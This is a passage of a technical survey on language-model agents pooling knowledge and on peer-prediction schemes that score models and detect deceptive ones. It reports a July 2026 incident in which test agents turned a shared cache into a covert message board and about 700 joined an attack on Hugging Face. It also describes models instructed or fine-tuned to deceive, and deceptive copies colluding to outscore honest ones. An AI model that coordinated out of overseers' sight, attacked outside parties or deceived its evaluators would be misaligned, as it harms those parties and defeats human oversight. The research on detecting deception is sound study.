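### Shared memory without a known partner

Agents can also combine what they know without realising that they are in a group. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues gave four copies of a model short arithmetic tasks and a place to store notes. The prompts described this place as part of the agent's own workspace and didn't mention other agents. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 659838, another had to add up the digits of 861298, and each had to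 report the product of the two sums. The sums are 39 and 34, so the product, 1,326, was distributed knowledge between them, but neither could calculate it alone.

With GPT-6 Astra, both agents gave the right product in 49 of 50 runs. When a second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description, the agents succeeded in 47 of 50. When each agent had a private store that looked exactly the same, they never succeeded in either version.

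Whether agents read each other's notes depended largely on one sentence in the prompt, which told them to check their workspace again before submitting. In both versions, some agent read another's note in all 50 runs with that sentence, and in only one run without it. Every agent in a pair looked at the store once at the start, when it was empty, so it had to look again to find its partner's number. Models also differed in whether they wrote notes at all. Gemini 3.7 Flash left none for the joint problem in 100 runs of the original experiment, but it solved the problem every time when the researchers put the missing numbers in the store themselves.

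Abrahamsson and colleagues do not claim that the agents meant to communicate, and their data give some reason to doubt it. With the sentence about checking again, GPT-6 Astra wrote its number down in every run, whether the store was shared or private. Of 381 agents that held half of a problem and had read another agent's note, only 21 mentioned another party in their recorded reasoning. The agents probably looked for a value under the name the task had given it.

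In this experiment, the agents pooled distributed knowledge without relying on common knowledge. Shared names for the missing numbers helped, but the agents had no reason to think anyone else could see the channel they used, so they could not even have common knowledge that the group existed. In the July 2026 case that prompted the study, by contrast, agents in OpenAI's test environments discovered a shared software cache, turned it into a message board and used it to organise. The evaluation group METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board and found that roughly 700 took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face.

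Nobody has yet shown that language models can establish common knowledge among themselves. Tianqi Song and colleagues propose a test in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). Several models would explore a grid, work out which colour of key opens a door, and unlock it together. Song and colleagues would count a fact as approximate common knowledge when the models agree about it and about each other's beliefs, have acknowledged this to each other, and have not changed their minds for three turns.

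The paper reports expected results but no data. Its definition checks only two levels of belief, and in the electronic mail game even ten levels of knowledge were not enough for coordination. In the proposed test, though, every message appears in a transcript that all agents can see. If the agents can rely on one another to read it, the transcript works like a public announcement, and the acknowledgements add little. A stricter test would have to drop some messages or hide them from some agents.

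### Adding an explicit epistemic model

Some designers avoid asking what a language model knows by keeping a separate record of what each agent has learned. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which a language model suggests actions and a program called the guard permits or refuses them according to the record.

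The formal version covers agents that share secrets in two-party calls. The states are the possible histories of calls, and two histories are in the same cell for an agent if the agent made the same calls and learned the same things from them. The calls alone don't determine the cell, because if Ann calls Clara, she hears one new secret if Clara has spoken to nobody and two if Clara has already spoken to Ben. Suppose Ann may call Ben only if she does not know his secret. The guard allows the first such call the language model suggests and records that Ann and Ben now each know both secrets, so it blocks a second.

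Nasiri and colleagues prove that changing the histories' probabilities never changes the guard's decisions about knowledge, as long as every history keeps a positive probability. As with the weld, a fact then has probability 1 for an agent exactly when the agent's cell guarantees it. They have not reported results from a working system, and their formal model does not yet cover free-form messages.

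*Grounded Continuation* (2026), by He, Hu and colleagues, describes a system that does work with ordinary conversation. A language model translates each remark into one or more of eight operations. For example, "I see 401 errors" becomes an observation, which works like a public announcement. Other operations put forward a hypothesis, withdraw one, or add a possibility that nobody had considered, which is a practical way to handle unawareness. A conventional program applies the operations to a finite set of states and records which claims depend on which, so when somebody withdraws a claim, it finds every conclusion that depended on it.

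The researchers tested five language models on a stream of numbered facts, more than a third of which were replaced by later ones. On questions that needed only one current fact, the system raised the models' accuracy from a range of 0.46–0.95 to 0.94–0.98. On another test, which changes the premises of an argument step by step, a small model with the system did better than GPT-4o without it. In these comparisons, the benchmarks supplied the updates in a structured form. When GPT-4o had to extract the updates from plain text instead, the system still did better than a method that simply retrieves relevant passages. But the program's guarantees apply only to how it handles the record, so they don't prevent errors when a remark is mistranslated into it.

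Such systems again have a state space, and the earlier definitions of individual and group knowledge apply to it. However, the knowledge is in the record, and the language model may fail to use it, like the models that read a whole puzzle and still gave the wrong answer. The record also contains only what passed through it. An agent doesn't need to report anything if the record already shows everything it has observed. But if Ann alone can see the dye, the crack appears in the record only when she reports it, and the guard cannot tell whether her report is true.

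## 2024 to 2026: scoring language models against one another

Language models now answer many questions that are hard to check, and researchers have begun to score the models with the payment schemes from the earlier sections. The payment becomes a score, used to rank models or reward them in training. Nobody has a state space for a language model, so researchers use a set of questions in place of the states and the answer a model would give by default in place of its signal. They replace the common prior with either counts of how often two models' answers match or a third model's predictions.

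The usual alternative is to have another language model judge the answers. This works badly when the judge is weaker than the models it grades, because it may score a convincing falsehood highly.

### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts a peer prediction mechanism that Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu designed for three agents. In each round, the scheme scores the answer of one model, the source. A second model is the target, and a third, the expert, predicts the target's answer.

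1. The expert reads the question and the source's answer, and assigns a probability to the answer that the target really gave.
2. The expert does the same without seeing the source's answer.
3. The source's score is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second.

The prompt presents the source and the target as two students called Alice and Bob. The expert sees three earlier questions with both students' answers, and then a new question with only Alice's. The researchers then insert Bob's actual answer and record the probability the expert gives it. All pairs of models take turns as source and target, and a model's final score is its average as a source. The answers include the models' reasoning and are usually 300 to 1,000 words long, so the reasoning affects the score much more than the final choice does.

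In the original peer prediction example, 75 per cent of raters see "high", but a rater who has seen "low" expects a peer to have seen "high" with probability 0.66. If the expert knows these numbers, this rater's average score is 0.66 × log(0.66/0.75) + 0.34 × log(0.34/0.25) = 0.020 for saying "low", and −0.018 for saying "high". If everybody always said "high", the expert would learn nothing from the source's answer, and every score would be zero.

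### What the theorems assume

In Qiu and colleagues' first theorem, each participant's signal is its personal answer. The participants and experts must share a prior over the possible combinations of these answers, but the designer need not know it. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected payoff. As in Kong and Schoenebeck's framework, an honest source's expected score is the mutual information between its answer and the target's, so lying cannot raise it, though answers in an agreed code can score as high as plain ones.

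The theorem concerns models that pursue a high score, either because training rewards it or because they reason about how to get it. Most of the models in the experiments were neither trained for a high score nor reasoning about how to get one, so the results show how well the score detects deception but provide little evidence about incentives.

The shared prior is unrealistic for models with different training, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Their second theorem replaces it with priors drawn independently from one population. With probability at least 1 − δ, no participant can then gain more than ε by deviating from honesty, provided that the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

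(16C/ε) × log(C/ε + N/δ).

N is the number of possible answers, and C limits both how strongly one answer can predict another and how far the priors can differ. With four options, C = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the condition requires 1,474 participants and as many experts. If an answer can be any text of up to 1,023 characters, an answer space Qiu and colleagues mention, it requires about 1.6 million of each. (Their proof refers to a term with ε² where the stated condition has ε. Using ε² would raise these numbers.) The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the scheme may work with far fewer models, as it had to in the main experiments, which used four participants and one expert.

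### Tests on deceptive models

In the training experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To repair the model, they first had four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answer questions from a pool of about 37,000. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. The researchers then trained the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs.

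This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on a judge's grades recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

The participants in each deception experiment were copies of one model with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and some had instructions to deceive. The experts and judges had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. The researchers measured how well a participant's scores predicted whether it was honest. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction did better as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The largest model in the study, with 405 billion parameters, was used only in a separate comparison of three sizes of Llama. That comparison involved no deception,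 and the larger models tended to score higher.

Qiu and colleagues explain the advantage of weak experts by comparing the expert to a juror. A weak juror has to rely on testimony, whereas a capable one gains little from it because they can work out the answer alone. Honest testimony therefore helps the weak juror more, and false testimony does more damage.

Size is only part of the explanation. When an expert with 360 million parameters compared honest and deceptive copies of Qwen 2.5 3B, it gave the honest copy the higher score on 80 per cent of questions. Qwen 2.5 7B did so on 81 per cent as the expert for a model about a fifth of its size, but Qwen 2.5 3B did so on only 44 per cent with participants more than twice its size.

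A further test used participating models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to check whether the scores predicted which individual answers were correct. The table gives the correlations.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
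| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues reply that a correlation between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label is always low, and that the correlation rises to 0.50 when they average over subjects. This explains why the correlations are small, but not why some are negative. With the 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The averages also range by subject from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

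The score may have succeeded simply by rewarding similarity to the majority, since three of the four copies in the training experiment were honest. To test this, Qiu and colleagues ran the deception test with models from three families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. They found the same trend, as they did with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. But with four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive copies scored higher than honest ones when they made up at least half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues leave protection against collusion as an open problem.

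### Peer elicitation games

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) score models using counts of answers instead of an expert. One model, the generator, answers a batch of questions. Three others, the discriminators, separately judge each answer as correct or incorrect. The designer rewards each pair of discriminators using Kong's determinant score. Each discriminator then shifts its probabilities towards the judgements that earn more. The majority verdict becomes the label for each answer, and the generator earns a reward for matching it. The method adjusts only the probabilities taken from the networks at the start and leaves the networks themselves unchanged.

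The generator and the discriminators had about 7 billion parameters each, and they played ten rounds on batches of eight questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four benchmarks. The first column shows the best majority-vote result among the four existing methods.

| Benchmark | Best existing method | Best single discriminator before the game | Majority vote after the game |
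|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6 | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0 | 82.9 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 60.0 | 62.7 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 18.1 | 17.4 | 22.5 |

Chen and colleagues stress the improvement over existing methods, which is about 9 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on MMLU. Part of it comes from weak discriminators catching up with the strongest one. On ARC-Challenge, one weak discriminator rose from 57 to 86 per cent, while the strongest rose from 83 to 85. The gain over the strongest discriminator alone is 4 points on ARC-Challenge and 8 on MMLU. On GPQA, even the improved result is worse than guessing among the four options. Chen and colleagues do not compare against a version that rewards the same three discriminators for plain agreement, so we cannot tell how much the determinant contributes.

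Chen and colleagues also prove that the discriminators' policies converge to "the unique Nash equilibrium", which they describe as truthful. But the full game, like the earlier schemes, has other equilibria, in which reports are uninformative or relabelled, and Chen and colleagues' proof that honesty is dominant makes an exception for relabelling.

They avoid this by restricting the policies to a neighbourhood of a truthful reference policy, which a designer could do by starting from a model already fine-tuned to be truthful. A small enough neighbourhood excludes both kinds of equilibrium. The theorem then shows that models that start out nearly truthful will become truthful, but it doesn't cover other models.

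Even this limited claim rests on the doubtful assumption that the payment is concave near honesty, meaning that each further step towards honesty adds less. Let α be the probability that a discriminator says "correct" about an answer it believes to be right, and β the same probability for an answer it believes to be wrong. By Kong's result, the expected payment is proportional to (α − β)². Raising α − β from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to this square, and raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19, so each step adds more than the last. A discriminator that starts near honesty should still move towards it, because a larger difference always increases the payment, but the published proof does not establish this.

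Because the difference α − β is squared, a discriminator that starts with α = 0.3 and β = 0.6 receives a larger payment as the difference falls from −0.3 towards −1. With informative peers, it would learn to report the opposite of what it believes. The gains on the first three benchmarks suggest that the tested models started with a positive difference.

### Errors that models share

Even if all the models are honest and relabelling is not a problem, their reports can still be false, and they may be false in the same way.

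*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed two collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models and the other from 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time in the larger collection and 60 per cent in the smaller one. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 13 and 33 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors than pairs of weak ones, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of questions, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of these.

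An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), looked at 160 questions that all 37 models it tested got wrong. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong option out of nine, and on six more, 36 of them did.

Some wrong options are plausible, so two models may choose the same one without having anything special in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this. For each pair of models, it takes five answers from each and compares all 25 pairings. The pair's baseline depends on how often the two models are wrong and how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. This helps explain why models fail together, but a score that uses only their reports will reward agreement whatever its cause.

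For example, suppose four models answer a question with four options. Three share a false belief and choose B, and the fourth correctly chooses A. The expert cannot solve the question, so at first it gives each option a probability of 0.25. It has seen that the models usually agree, so after reading a source's answer it gives that option 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. Each model that chose B then scores (2 × log 2.8 + log 0.4) / 3 = 0.38, and the one that chose A scores log 0.4 = −0.92.

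All four models were honest, so the theorems still hold. But if the designer trains the models on these scores, the correct model will learn to repeat the common mistake. Models used as judges have a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues found that they overrate models less accurate than themselves because they mark shared errors as correct.

### Whether copies are independent

Chen and colleagues argue that their discriminators' reports are independent given the truth because the models run separately. Separate runs prevent the models from exchanging messages and keep the randomness in one answer from affecting another, but the models can still tend towards the same errors. If a model gives the same false answer to a particular question 90 per cent of the time, two separate copies will both give it 81 per cent of the time. Different models can share errors too, as the measurements above show.

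The incentive for honesty remains even when errors are correlated, because neither Kong's determinant argument nor Qiu and colleagues' first theorem requires errors to be independent given the truth. But correlated errors make agreement weaker evidence. If three discriminators are each right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently, their majority is right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if they always make the same errors.

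Copies of a model can also easily follow the same irrelevant rule, and the determinant score would reward them for it. Kong's example is answering by the question's first letter. Qiu and colleagues' scheme offers some protection, because the expert reads the question before making both of its predictions. If the expert can work out the rule from earlier examples, the source's answer doesn't improve its prediction and gets no reward. But a very weak expert might miss the rule.

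Equilibrium is less reassuring for copies as well, because when training updates weights that all of them share, no copy changes alone.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DarkForest*, a system that combines several models' answers, accept that separately run models may have training data, architecture or fine-tuning in common. They reduce the weight of agreement between two related models by the factor

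(r − m) / (1 − m),

where r is how often the pair is right when it agrees, and m is the accuracy of the better model. Suppose both models are right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, they would be right in 94 per cent of the cases where they agree, and the factor would be 0.71. If they are right in only 82 per cent of those cases, it is 0.10. To calculate r and m, the designer needs questions with known answers, which the peer schemes were supposed to make unnecessary.

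### Consistency within one model

If models' answers are so closely related, a designer might look for agreement within a single model instead. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this with a method called internal coherence maximisation. A model labels a set of claims as true or false, and an algorithm searches for the labels that predict one another best. For each claim, the model reads all the other claims with their labels and gives a probability for this claim's label. The score of a whole set of labels is

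w × (the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities) − (the number of contradictions),

where w is a weight that the researchers choose. They count only simple contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum that both have the label "true".

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but does so less often as the search goes on.

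Uninformative labels are a danger here too, because a model can easily predict labels that are all "true". Counting contradictions prevents this. When the researchers left out the count, the search nearly always ended in such labels on one of their three main tasks. Swapped labels are a smaller problem than in the payment schemes. If the claims compare two options, reversing every label creates no contradictions, but the model has learned from ordinary text what "true" means, so it assigns the correct labels a higher probability.

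Llama models trained on these labels were almost as accurate as those trained on correct labels. They scored 77.0 per cent against 78.1 on checking solutions to school mathematics problems, and 90.9 against 92.0 on common misconceptions. On choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, they scored 68.0 per cent, compared with 65.5 for models trained on human labels. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Another Claude model gave those scores, so they are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures.

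The method can only bring out a concept that is already salient to the model. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, it did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason by showing that this method, debate between models and some other forms of self-improvement all search, exactly or approximately, for the set of answers that is jointly most likely under the pretrained model. They succeed when that model already approximates the process that generates the data well. A widespread misconception that the model has learned may therefore be perfectly coherent.

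Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test sets are too easy because truth is often the most noticeable difference between the claims, about half the claims are true, and every claim has a definite answer. They built sets without these advantages. Instead of Wen and colleagues' search, they tested a procedure that uses less computation and produces labels of similar accuracy, along with several methods for finding truth in a model's activations.

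One set of claims consisted of politicians' statements, which most methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. A second tested whether the methods could detect malicious bash scripts (lists of computer commands) after training on scripts that were 99 or 100 per cent harmless. A third mixed mathematics with political opinions to test whether the methods would give confident predictions about the mathematics and uncertain ones about the opinions. No method did reliably well on any of the three. Combining several predictors, or adding easy examples with known answers, helped only partly.
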